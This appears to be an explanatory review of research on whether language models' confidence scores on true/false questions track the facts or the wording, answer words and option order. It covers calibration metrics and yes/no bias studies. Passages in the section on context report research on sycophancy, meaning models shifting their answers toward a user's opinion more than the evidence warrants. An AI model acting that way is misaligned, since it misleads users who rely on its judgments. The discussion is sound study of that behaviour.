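# Whether language models' confidence in true/false answers tracks the facts or the form of the response

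## What confidence in a true/false answer is and how it is tested

A language model is a program that predicts text. It assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next in a text, and a chatbot builds its reply by picking tokens one at a time from those probabilities. People now use language models to check facts, in the simplest case by giving the model a claim and asking whether it is true. The model's answer is a *verdict*, "true" or "false" in whatever words the prompt allows, and one can also get a number for how sure the model is. If that number tracked the facts, a newsroom or a clinic could act on the confident verdicts and pass the doubtful ones to a person. But the number can also depend on which word carries the verdict, how somebody spelled the answer, who supposedly gave it, or what came up earlier in the conversation. These are all part of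 the *form* of the exchange, meaning everything in the question, answer and dialogue that can change while the fact at issue stays the same.

A *base model* has learned only to continue text. An *instruction-tuned model* is one that developers have trained further to act as an assistant. It still only continues a sequence of tokens, according to Hugging Face's programming guide *Chat templates*. A conversation reaches it as one long string, in which special markers, called the *chat template*, show where the user's turn stops and the assistant's begins. An experimenter can put the same sentence in either turn, so the template is part of the form. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense found in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) that the further training also tends to worsen the match between confidence and accuracy.

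### Three ways to get a number

A model asked whether Sydney is the capital of Australia (the capital is Canberra) might give "No" a probability of 0.72 as the start of its reply and "Yes" 0.08, with the other 0.20 spread over openings like "Actually". The 0.72 is a *token confidence*, the probability the model assigns to the words of an answer, read from its output distribution. "No" is the *answer word*, the word or letter that gives the verdict. Experimenters often ignore the other openings and divide the probability of "No" by the total for the two answer words, 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.90. *IntroConformal* (2026), a method for checking statements about images, normalises "Yes" against "No" in this way. The result doesn't show how likely the model was to use either answer word, so a model that gave "No" 0.09 and "Yes" 0.01 would also come out at 0.90.

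When an answer has more than one token, the token probabilities must be combined into a single score. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean, so that long answers do not score low merely for being long. For example, two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 score √0.36 = 0.6, while plain multiplication gives 0.36.

The second way is to show the model a proposed answer and ask whether it is true. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) named the resulting probability *P(True)* and reported encouraging results with it. The prompt contains a question, a proposed answer and two options, (A) True and (B) False, and the researchers read the probability the model gives each letter. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) drops the question and puts a bare statement above the same two options. For the Sydney claim, P(True)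 might be 0.10.

Other versions read the word "True" itself, and then somebody has to decide what counts as that word, since "True", "true" and "True" with a space in front can all be separate tokens. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, starts from the logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. He adds up the exponentials of the logits for all spellings of "True", takes the logarithm to get a combined score T, does the same for "False" to get F, and computes

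P(True) = 1 / (1 + e^−(T − F)).

*Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) uses the same formula but takes T and F from the highest-scoring spelling of each word. This choice can change the confidence computed from the same model output. If two spellings of "True" and one of "False" have equal logits, and the rest are negligible, adding across spellings gives 0.67 and taking the highest gives 0.50.

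The third way is to ask the model how sure it is. *Stated confidence* is the probability or verbal rating it writes in reply, which the papers mostly call verbalized confidence. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) request the answer and its probability either in one reply or in two rounds. They also let the model choose a phrase such as "Almost certain", which they then convert into a number. One conversion uses a survey of 123 people, and another uses how often the model is right when it writes each phrase. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues space seven phrases evenly from "very low" at 0 to "very high" at 1. Stated confidence can be measured on commercial models whose token probabilities are hidden, but the prompt can influence it as much as any other generated text.

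P(True) is the probability that a claim is true, while confidence in a verdict is the probability that the verdict is right. When the verdict is "false", each is 1 minus the other, so a P(True) of 0.10 and a confidence of 0.90 express the same opinion. If a model answers "no" and then writes "10%", a reader cannot tell whether 10% is the chance that the claim is true or the chance that the "no" is right. Some prompts try to prevent this ambiguity. For example, *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) asks for the probability that the exact displayed claim is true and adds that this value "never represents confidence in the response". One should compare the probability of a claim with whether the claim is true, and confidence in a verdict with whether the verdict is right.

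### Calibration and ranking

*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Perfect calibration requires this at every level of confidence, which no finite set of answers can establish, so researchers group answers with similar confidence into bins. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and mean confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

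ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|.

A perfect expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. Guo and colleagues group answers into confidence bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of answers in each bin, so ECE figures from different papers are not strictly comparable.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The *Brier score* reflects both ranking and calibration. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better.

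Here are ten invented verdicts, with bins 0.1 wide.

| Answer | Right or wrong | Original confidence | All lowered by 0.10 | Scores of 4 and 9 exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 2 | right | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| 3 | right | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 4 | right | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| 6 | right | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 7 | right | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
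| 8 | right | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| **ECE** | | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

In the original column, the upper five answers have a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.80, and the lower five have a mean confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.60. Both gaps are 0.15, so the ECE is also 0.15. The seven right and three wrong answers form 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Answers 1 to 4 have higher confidence than all three wrong answers, which accounts for 12 pairs, and answers 6 to 8 have higher confidence than only the last two, which accounts for 6 more. The right answer therefore has higher confidence in 18 of the 21 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 18 / 21 = 0.86.

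Lowering every score by 0.10 is a *level shift*, a change that raises or lowers confidence scores without changing their order. It helps here because the model was overconfident. ECE drops to 0.05, and the results of all 21 comparisons stay the same. Exchanging the scores of answers 4 and 9 is an *order change*, a change in which answers get the higher confidence. Accuracy falls to 0.60 in the upper bin and rises to 0.80 in the lower bin, so ECE becomes 0.20. The correct answer now has the higher score in only 13 of the 21 pairs.

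The difference matters in practice because level shifts are easy to correct. Guo and colleagues describe Platt scaling, which multiplies the model's raw score by one constant and adds another, both fitted on answers whose correctness is known. A positive multiplier preserves the order of the scores, so this rescaling can remove a level shift but cannot undo an order change.

ECE alone can miss how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Swapping answers 4 and 5, which share a bin, leaves ECE at 0.15 but lowers AUROC to 0.81. If all ten answers have a confidence of 0.70, their overall accuracy, ECE is zero even though confidence no longer separates correct from incorrect answers at all. The Brier score is then 0.21, about the same as for the original column, so the original overconfidence had cancelled the benefit of a decent ranking. Tian and colleagues illustrate the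 same problem with a system that guesses at random between two options and always reports 50% confidence.

On true/false questions, a model's confidence in its verdicts can look calibrated even when the model is biased towards "true". Suppose that 80% of the claims to which it gives a P(True) of 0.9 are true, and none of those to which it gives 0.1 are. Every P(True) is 0.1 too high, so the ECE for the probability of the claim is 0.10. But the model's confidence in its verdict is 0.9 for both groups, since it answers "true" to the first and "false" to the second. Its verdicts are right 80% of the time in the first group and always in the second. If the groups are equally large, that is 90% overall, so the ECE for confidence in the verdict is zero. A uniform shift in P(True) can also change which verdict has the higher confidence. Claims at 0.30 and 0.65 give a "false" with confidence 0.70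 and a "true" with confidence 0.65. Adding 0.10 to both probabilities changes the confidences to 0.60 and 0.75, which reverses their order.

### Two tests

Experimenters can test what P(True) tracks by changing the correct answer while keeping the form of the question, or by changing only the form. In the first test, they replace "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" with "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?", and P(True) should rise. In the second, they ask about Sydney again but request "false" instead of "no", swap the order of the options, or reword the instruction, and P(True) should stay the same. Negation gives a useful variant of the second test. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025) requires that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. If "Sydney is the capital" gets 0.10 and "Sydney is not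 the capital" gets 0.70, the probabilities are inconsistent, and experimenters can detect this without knowing which statement is true.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) defines these ideas formally. A confidence score is *robust* if it changes by no more than a small amount ε when the prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. It is *stable* if it changes by no more than ε between two phrasings of the same answer, and *sensitive* if answers with different meanings get scores more than ε apart. A good score could fail the sensitivity condition by putting both Sydney and Melbourne near zero as answers for the capital of Australia, since both are wrong. A score can also meet the condition while rating a wrong answer above the right one.

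The first test works best when the question is held fixed, and Xia and colleagues show why with a simulation that involves no language model. Each simulated question has its own difficulty, and the score for any answer is the chance that an answer to that question is right. Although this score ignores the answer itself, it reaches an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, because easy questions get more right answers. A true/false score could benefit similarly from the topic if the test set contained more true claims about familiar subjects than about obscure ones. Pairing a true and a false claim on the same subject removes that advantage.

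A score can pass the first test and fail the second, as an example in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), shows. *Pander Score* (2026) prefers this scale because equal steps on it multiply the odds by equal factors, while similar steps in probability may not: going from 0.50 to 0.55 moves the odds from 1:1 to about 1.2:1, but going from 0.95 to 0.99 moves them from 19:1 to 99:1. Suppose that under a plain wording the log-odds of "True" are +1 for true claims and −1 for false ones, and that a second wording adds 3 to both. The probabilities are then 0.73 for true claims and 0.27 for false ones under the plain wording, and 0.98 and 0.88 under the second. Within each wording, every true claim scores higher than every false one, so AUROC is a perfect 1. But a false claim in the second wording, at 0.88, scores higher than a true claim in the first, at 0.73, and is also judged "true". If the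 two wordings are mixed in equal parts, AUROC falls to 0.75.

An experiment that uses one wording throughout cannot detect this, because the added 3 is the same for every claim. The 3 changes the order of claims only when the comparison spans different wordings. Subtracting it would correct the order, which is feasible for two fixed prompts but much less so for an open conversation.

### When context should change the answer

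Some changes to a prompt bring evidence, and a model that ignored them would be making a mistake too. Bayes' rule, the standard account of how new information should alter a probability, has a compact form in odds:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the new information would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.30, or odds of 3:7, and then reads that a reference work endorses it. If that work endorses 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, the ratio is 9, the odds become 27:7, and the probability should rise to 0.79. If it endorses true and false claims equally often, the ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 0.30. Asking for "True" instead of "yes" also has a ratio of 1, because the experimenter's choice of answer word doesn't depend on whether the claim is true.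 The strict form of the second test applies to changes with a ratio of 1. For other changes, the model errs if its confidence moves more or less than the evidence warrants.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) argue in *BASIL* that a user's opinion can count as evidence, so a shift towards it does not by itself demonstrate sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users more than is justified. They compare three conditions: no outside opinion, an opinion from an unnamed third party, and the same opinion from the user. They measure deference as how much further the model shifts for the user than for the third party. That seems fair for questions on which a user and a stranger are equally well informed, but it would be unfair for a question about the user's own street. For their other measure, they ask the model for its starting probability and for the likelihoods, use Bayes' rule to calculate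 what its final probability should be, and compare this with its actual final probability. This measure needs no answer key, but it therefore tests only coherence, and a model with absurd likelihoods could do well on it.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, propose judging a change of answer by the support available beforehand rather than by whether the new answer turns out to be correct, because good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer and a baseless assertion is sometimes true. On this view, a model that repeats a rare misprint from a reliable encyclopedia has done nothing wrong. They treat Bayes' rule as a reference point and not as a description of what models do, since in ordinary conversation nobody knows the starting odds or exactly how reliable a speaker is. Some cases are still clear, such as a plainly false assertion with no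 support or a correction from a dependable source. They leave open how much weight a model should give to a user who claims expertise or merely sounds certain, and say this depends partly on the stakes and the system's intended role.

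## Evidence that confidence follows the truth

The case for trusting these scores begins with a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They tested four base models, ranging from 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). All four are far weaker than today's models, and few people would now check facts with a base model. Later researchers still use the study's methods, with mixed results.

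### The 2022 experiments

The researchers began with multiple-choice questions from BIG Bench and MMLU, two large collections of tests, and from smaller sets such as TruthfulQA, which targets popular misconceptions. The prompt labeled the options with letters, and the model answered with just a letter. The largest model's probabilities matched its accuracy well, even on TruthfulQA. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and it also improved when the prompt included a few solved examples. Across the BIG Bench tasks, however, there was no noticeable correlation between calibration and accuracy.

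They then turned the BIG Bench questions into true/false ones with the P(True) prompt. The prompt opens with "Question: Who was the first president of the United States?", followed by "Proposed Answer: George Washington" on the next line. "Is the proposed answer:" and the two lettered options come next, and the last line is "The proposed answer is:". Each question appeared twice, once with the correct answer and once with a random wrong option. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

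Because of this pairing, question difficulty cannot explain the result. But a random wrong option can be very easy to reject, such as Michael Jackson as the first president.

The model had more difficulty judging its own answers. It wrote an answer to a trivia question, a sum, a school maths problem, a programming task or a passage with a missing word, and then judged that answer with the same True/False prompt. With a fixed prompt of six worked examples, the largest model's P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones but was poorly calibrated. In arithmetic, almost every answer got a P(True) above 0.5. Adding more examples from the same test mainly improved calibration and did little to improve AUROC, so most of the error behaved like a shift in the overall level of P(True). Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model has difficulty judging its own answers because they lie close to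 its boundary between right and wrong. In support, they found that models of every size could judge the answers of smaller models more easily.

The judgements improved when the model first saw several of its own answers. The researchers drew five answers to the same question, listed them as "brainstormed ideas", and asked the model to judge one of them. For the third US president, the list might contain Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each, with Monroe as the answer to judge. Performance rose significantly on trivia, arithmetic and missing words, but less on programming and maths problems, where answers are long. Some of the gain could come from counting repeated answers, since the list shows which answer the model gives most often. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right substantially more often than answers in general, and this advantage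 grew with model size. The researchers concluded that larger models were improving faster at checking answers than at producing them.

The researchers also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the largest model predicted an 18% chance that it would be right. This rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, which contains the answer. To test whether such predictions measure only how hard a question is for any model, the researchers compared two models of equal size, trained on different data, on trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average prediction was 0.46 on the questions only it could answer and 0.41 on those only model B could answer. Model B's averages were 0.48 on its own questions and 0.41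 on A's. Each model's predictions therefore partly reflected what that particular model could answer, but the difference was small.

### "In the right format"

Kadavath and colleagues limited their main claim to questions in "the right format", since format affected calibration in their results. Calibration was worse when the model had to write out the chosen option instead of its letter. They also thought it crucial that the model see the options before answering. Otherwise it has to divide its probability among many ways of saying the same thing, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

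When the researchers replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply. Even the largest model chose the new option too rarely, and five or even twenty solved examples did not fix this. A model only has to compare ordinary options with each other, but to choose "none of the above" it has to judge every other option false. Good calibration on multiple-choice questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge a single claim, and the true/false results are much more relevant.

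The evidence has two other limits. An assistant version of the models was badly calibrated until the researchers rescaled its probabilities. The experiments also could not distinguish what is true from what people generally say, because base models learn from human writing.

Later work has found that P(True) can fail on newer models. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) covers five models on questions about tables. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.81, but P(True) had only 0.51, which is about chance. For GPT-4o-mini, P(True) reached 0.61. Stated confidence was also unreliable across the five models, doing substantially better than chance only for Gemini.

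### Whether models act on their confidence

A model might write "90% sure" only because people often write such things, and the number would then be unrelated to anything else the model does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this by letting models decline to answer. They posed 1,000 factual questions with four options each to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, none of which is still a leading model.

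In the first phase, the models had to choose one of four answers. The researchers recorded the token confidence and rescaled it without changing the ranking of the values. In a separate request, they asked the models to rate their confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In the second phase, the same questions came with a fifth option, to decline, and a warning that it was better to be safe than sorry. GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions and answered 69% of the rest correctly, a modest gain over the 64% it scored when it had to answer everything.

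The first-phase token confidence predicted which questions GPT-4o would decline to answer. An increase of 0.10 in confidence lowered the probability of declining by about 12 percentage points. The researchers also tested whether they could predict declining from the question's difficulty, topic and wording, or from how easily they could find relevant text on Wikipedia. The effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of any of these.

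In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues changed Gemma's activations, the long lists of numbers a model computes while processing a prompt. They first averaged the activations over 25 questions that Gemma had answered correctly with high confidence, and subtracted the average over 25 that it had answered correctly with low confidence. Because all 50 answers were correct, the result could not simply be a difference between right and wrong answers. They then added this difference to Gemma's activations, or subtracted it, on 500 other questions. Without intervention, Gemma declined 28% of them. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

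The researchers calculated that 67% of this effect came from a shift in confidence and 26% from a change in how Gemma turned confidence into a decision. The first figure is less informative than it looks, because the shift they measured is very close to the effect itself. They defined it as the change in the probability of the best answer minus the change in the probability of declining. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it declined exactly when declining was more probable than any answer. They also built the intervention from the same difference in probabilities, so it may have pushed Gemma directly towards or away from declining. The second phase does not have this problem, because the researchers measured confidence before declining was possible.

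In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to decline to answer whenever their confidence was below a threshold, which varied from 0 to 100%. The threshold and the first-phase confidence influenced GPT-4o about equally, but it was far too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it declined half the time at a threshold of only about 46%. The instruction hardly affected Gemma at first, so the researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best. Whether Gemma acted on its confidence therefore depended on the wording of the instruction.

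Kumaran and colleagues found that a confidence score taken from one task predicted whether a model would decline to answer in another, even though the model had not yet written anything about how sure it was. This is good evidence that confidence plays a role in the model's decisions and is not only a manner of speaking. On the 1,000 questions, token confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the model, compared with 0.53 to 0.60 for stated confidence. (For GPT-4o, token confidence reached 0.75 on these questions and 0.90 on a separate set used for calibration.) Yet stated confidence still helped to predict declining in all four models after accounting for token confidence, which suggests that a model can act on a confidence signal that has little to do with whether it is right.

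### Results on recent models

The figures are much higher in a test from September 2026. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, gave 100 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model stated a confidence along with its answer. In a second request it wrote down a probability that the answer was true, which the researchers call P(True), although they did not read it from the token probabilities as the 2022 study did. They also had each model answer the question three more times and counted how many of these answers matched the original. The AUROCs were:

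| Signal | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| P(True), as a written number | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.765 | 0.790 |

Agreement did worst because a model can repeat a mistake. All three extra answers matched the original in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. Agreement is also coarse, since three extra answers allow only four values. Averaging it with stated confidence brought no reliable improvement.

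Nine and eight errors are very few. One more DeepSeek error, with higher confidence than every right answer, would have lowered the AUROC of its stated confidence from 0.96 to 0.86. The results also depend on the answer key. Meyer and colleagues inspected every answer marked wrong and found that four of DeepSeek's and three of Sonnet's were right. For example, the key credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, when the correct number is eight. A confident right answer that is marked wrong looks like overconfidence, so this correction was reasonable, but they did not also check the answers marked right.

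Another test used separate factual claims, which are closer to true/false questions. DeepSeek wrote 100 claims about 20 people and gave a confidence for each claim. Wikipedia supported 83 claims and contradicted five, and the other 12 could not be classed as either. Mean confidence was 0.92 for supported claims and 0.83 for contradicted ones, with an AUROC of 0.88. Supported claims usually received higher confidence than contradicted ones, but a reader who saw 83% next to a false claim would probably have believed it.

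Other tests of recent models give a wider range of results. *EarthRecord* (2026) uses questions about satellite images, *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) uses medical questions, and *When Words Fall Short* (2026) uses maths problems. Two more medical studies, *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) and *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), use the probability of the chosen option. The first of these tests models that supply such probabilities directly.

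| Source | Questions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| *EarthRecord* | Satellite images | Claude Sonnet 5.5: 0.84; Claude Opus 5.5: 0.79; GPT-6 Sol: 0.76; Claude Haiku 5.5: 0.70; Gemini 3 Flash: 0.67 |
| *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* | Medical reasoning | GPT-5: 0.92; GPT-5-nano: 0.64 |
| *When Words Fall Short* | Maths | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: 0.69; GPT-5 mini: 0.64; Claude Haiku 4.5: 0.58 |
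| *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* | Medical multiple choice | GPT-6 Luna Decisions: 0.90; five other models: 0.78 to 0.90 |
| *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* | Rheumatology cases | GPT-6 Sol: 0.78 |

All of these AUROC values are above chance, some only slightly. They can't be used to rank the models, because AUROC depends on the questions as well as the model, and some of the samples are small. The value for GPT-6 Sol on rheumatology comes from 52 cases and has a 95% confidence interval from 0.64 to 0.91. AUROC is also hard to measure for strong models because they tend to make few errors. GPT-5.5 made none on the medical reasoning test, so its AUROC is undefined, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna made too few on an easier rheumatology exam to give a figure.

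Even where the ranking is good, the same stated confidence can correspond to different accuracy in different models. In *EarthRecord*, Gemini 3 Flash stated a confidence of at least 0.9 in 89% of its runs and was right in 85% of those. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 2% of its runs and was right in all of those. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, found a similar contrast on a quiz about charts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both got 97% right, with mean confidences of 98% and 89% respectively. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 84% right, with a mean confidence of 98%. Sánchez concludes that on a harder task, finding evidence in a folder of financial documents, models state the same confidence whether they are right or wrong.

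*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison, though it has no AUROC. It tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, while a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Claude Opus 4.6 got 76% of the questions right. It would have scored 0.18 if it had stated 76% every time, so its confidence clearly helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, which is worse than if it had always stated its average accuracy. Larger models generally scored better than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models did not always beat older ones.

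Some of that success may have come from recognising types of question. A quarter of the test consists of questions that only someone who had been there could answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Models tended to state about 25% confidence on these, the right figure for a blind guess among four options. A model that does this and is confident in arithmetic gets a good Brier score, even if it cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones within either type.

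### What one format cannot show

Together, these results are strong evidence against the view that confidence reflects only the form of the response. Scores are usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones across many models and subjects, and in the 2022 true/false test the difficulty of the question cannot explain the difference. But almost all of these figures compare scores from a single prompt, so AUROC could not detect a preference that raised every score equally.

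In the 2022 prompt, "True" was always option (A), so a preference for the word "True" or for the letter A would have raised every P(True). The model was well calibrated on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which suggests that any such preference was small for that prompt and that model. This doesn't show what would have happened with "yes" and "no", or with "False" listed first. Such a preference could partly explain why almost every P(True) was above 0.5 on the models' own arithmetic answers, although right answers still tended to score higher. When Meyer and colleagues varied the wording of their request for confidence in the same answers, some scores crossed a cutoff of 0.8.

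## Preferences for "yes", "no", "True" or "False"

People who answer surveys tend to agree with the statements they read, whatever they actually believe. Survey researchers call this acquiescence bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for the same tendency in five models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o. They worked through nine tasks on legal texts, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. Every question had two possible answers, such as "valid" and "void" for a contract clause, and Braun asked it in five ways:

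- a neutral choice: what kind of clause is this, "Valid" or "Void"?
- a plain yes/no question: is this clause valid?
- do you agree that this clause is valid?
- don't you agree that this clause is valid?
- do you disagree that this clause is valid?

In English, replacing the neutral choice with a plain yes/no question increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by between 31% (Llama 3.3 70B) and 203% (Mistral). "Do you agree" had a similar effect, and "don't you agree" a somewhat smaller one. The percentages are large partly because some models rarely chose the equivalent of "no" in the neutral version. Gemma's 144% increase, for example, took its share of such answers from 12% to 29%.

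There was no clear pattern in the other two languages. In German, three models answered "no" more often when asked the plain yes/no question, and two did so less often. In Polish, the number of "no" answers rose by 536% for Gemma and fell by 29% for Llama 3.1 8B.

In the "disagree" question, "no" means that the clause is valid. Braun found that four of the five models answered "no" more often than they had chosen "void" in the neutral version, by 6% to 292%, while Llama 3.3 70B did so 83% less often. Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" whether it expresses agreement or disagreement.

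That comparison uses the wrong baseline. The right one is the number of "valid" answers, because a consistent model would say "no" to "do you disagree that this clause is valid?" as often as it had chosen "valid" before. The table below gives Braun's English counts as shares of all 3,394 questions. For a consistent model, the first two figures in a row would match, and so would the last two.

| Model | Second option, neutral | "No" to the plain question | First option, neutral | "No" to "do you disagree" |
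|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 41% | 86% | 41% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20% | 62% | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12% | 29% | 88% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48% | 63% | 52% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 63% | 63% | 43% |

All five models said "no" to the "disagree" question less often than their neutral answers imply. The counts therefore fit a tendency to reject the proposed label better than a bias toward the word "no", since the models answered "no, it isn't valid" to one question and "yes, I disagree" to the other. But the neutral answers may themselves be biased. The first option in the neutral question was always the label that the yes/no questions proposed, so a habit of choosing the first option would produce the same table.

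Braun also counted answers and did not record confidence. A small change in probability on close questions could change many answers, and so could a large change on all questions. The effect of saying "no" more often on accuracy depends on the errors a model was already making. It improved Mistral's accuracy on one task, where the model had wrongly accepted nearly half of the statements, but reduced Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on another, where that model had wrongly accepted only 2%.

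### Separating the verdict, the word and the position

In an ordinary yes/no question, answering "yes" means accepting the claim, using a particular word, and choosing the option the prompt usually lists first. To find out which of these affects a model's answer, an experimenter has to change one while holding the others fixed.

In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025) asked five models, playing the part of survey respondents, whether news headlines were positive or negative. The models called 23% of the headlines positive on average when "Yes" meant positive, and 59% when the question asked whether the headline was negative, so that "No" meant positive. They called 25% positive when they answered with the arbitrary letters K and L, each of which stood for "positive" half the time, and 40% when they rated headlines on a six-point scale. The models seem to have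 favoured the word "No", and also to have favoured negative verdicts whenever they had only two options. But the question changed along with the meaning of "Yes" and "No", so the apparent preference for "No" could partly be a reaction to the question.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, used a much larger study to separate all three. It ran 1.35 million trials on ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models, using twenty moral dilemmas and various reasoning settings.

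Huang asks a model whether it approves of an action and whether it opposes the action, changing only the verb. A model with a settled view should answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. The score is the probability that the model endorses the action when "yes" means endorsement, minus the probability that it does so when "no" means endorsement. A consistent model scores 0, one that answers "yes" to both questions scores +1, and one that answers "no" to both scores −1.

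The next step is to ask both questions again with "no" printed before "yes". The score stays the same if the model favours a word, but changes sign if it favours a position. Half the sum of the two scores is therefore the effect of the word, and half the difference is the effect of the position. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning turned off, scored −0.91 with "yes" first and −0.49 with "no" first, which gives a word effect of −0.70, towards "no", and a position effect of −0.21, towards the option printed last.

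The word effect could still be a preference for a verdict, since "no" also rejects what the question proposes. Huang therefore replaced the words with letters. A stood for yes and B for no in some prompts, and the reverse in others, again in both printed orders and with both verbs. Averaging over the eight combinations cancels any preference for a letter or a position. If the model still tends to say yes to both "approve" and "oppose", it favours the affirmative verdict.

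This verdict effect was only +0.04 for Sonnet 4.5, indistinguishable from zero. Claude Haiku 4.5's results were similar, with a word effect of −0.40, a position effect of −0.33 and a verdict effect of +0.03. These two models said "no" to both questions mainly because of the word and its position. GPT-5.6 Luna, without reasoning, looked consistent in the ordinary yes/no test, with a score of −0.08, but its verdict effect with letters was +0.42. An equal preference for the word "no" could have hidden a preference for affirming in the yes/no test.

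The result for Luna depends heavily on the wording, though. The original test changed only the verb. When Huang rewrote the whole question around the opposite action, Luna's verdict effect dropped to between +0.07 and +0.13, with confidence intervals that include zero. Reasoning moved Sonnet 4.5's yes/no score 0.70 closer to zero. Luna's yes/no score barely changed with reasoning, but its verdict effect fell from 0.42 to 0.22.

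These questions are all moral and have no answer key, so the study could not measure whether the biases made any verdict less accurate. It also found that the biases were largest on dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided and almost disappeared where it strongly favored one answer. A model presumably strongly favors one answer when asked whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, but it may be as undecided about an obscure fact as about a hard dilemma.

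Huang worked around the problem by letting models state their decision in their own words and having another model classify it. Classifiers from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the answers. But this solves the problem only for verdicts, because a free-form answer has no single word whose probability could serve as a confidence score.

### The direction depends on the model

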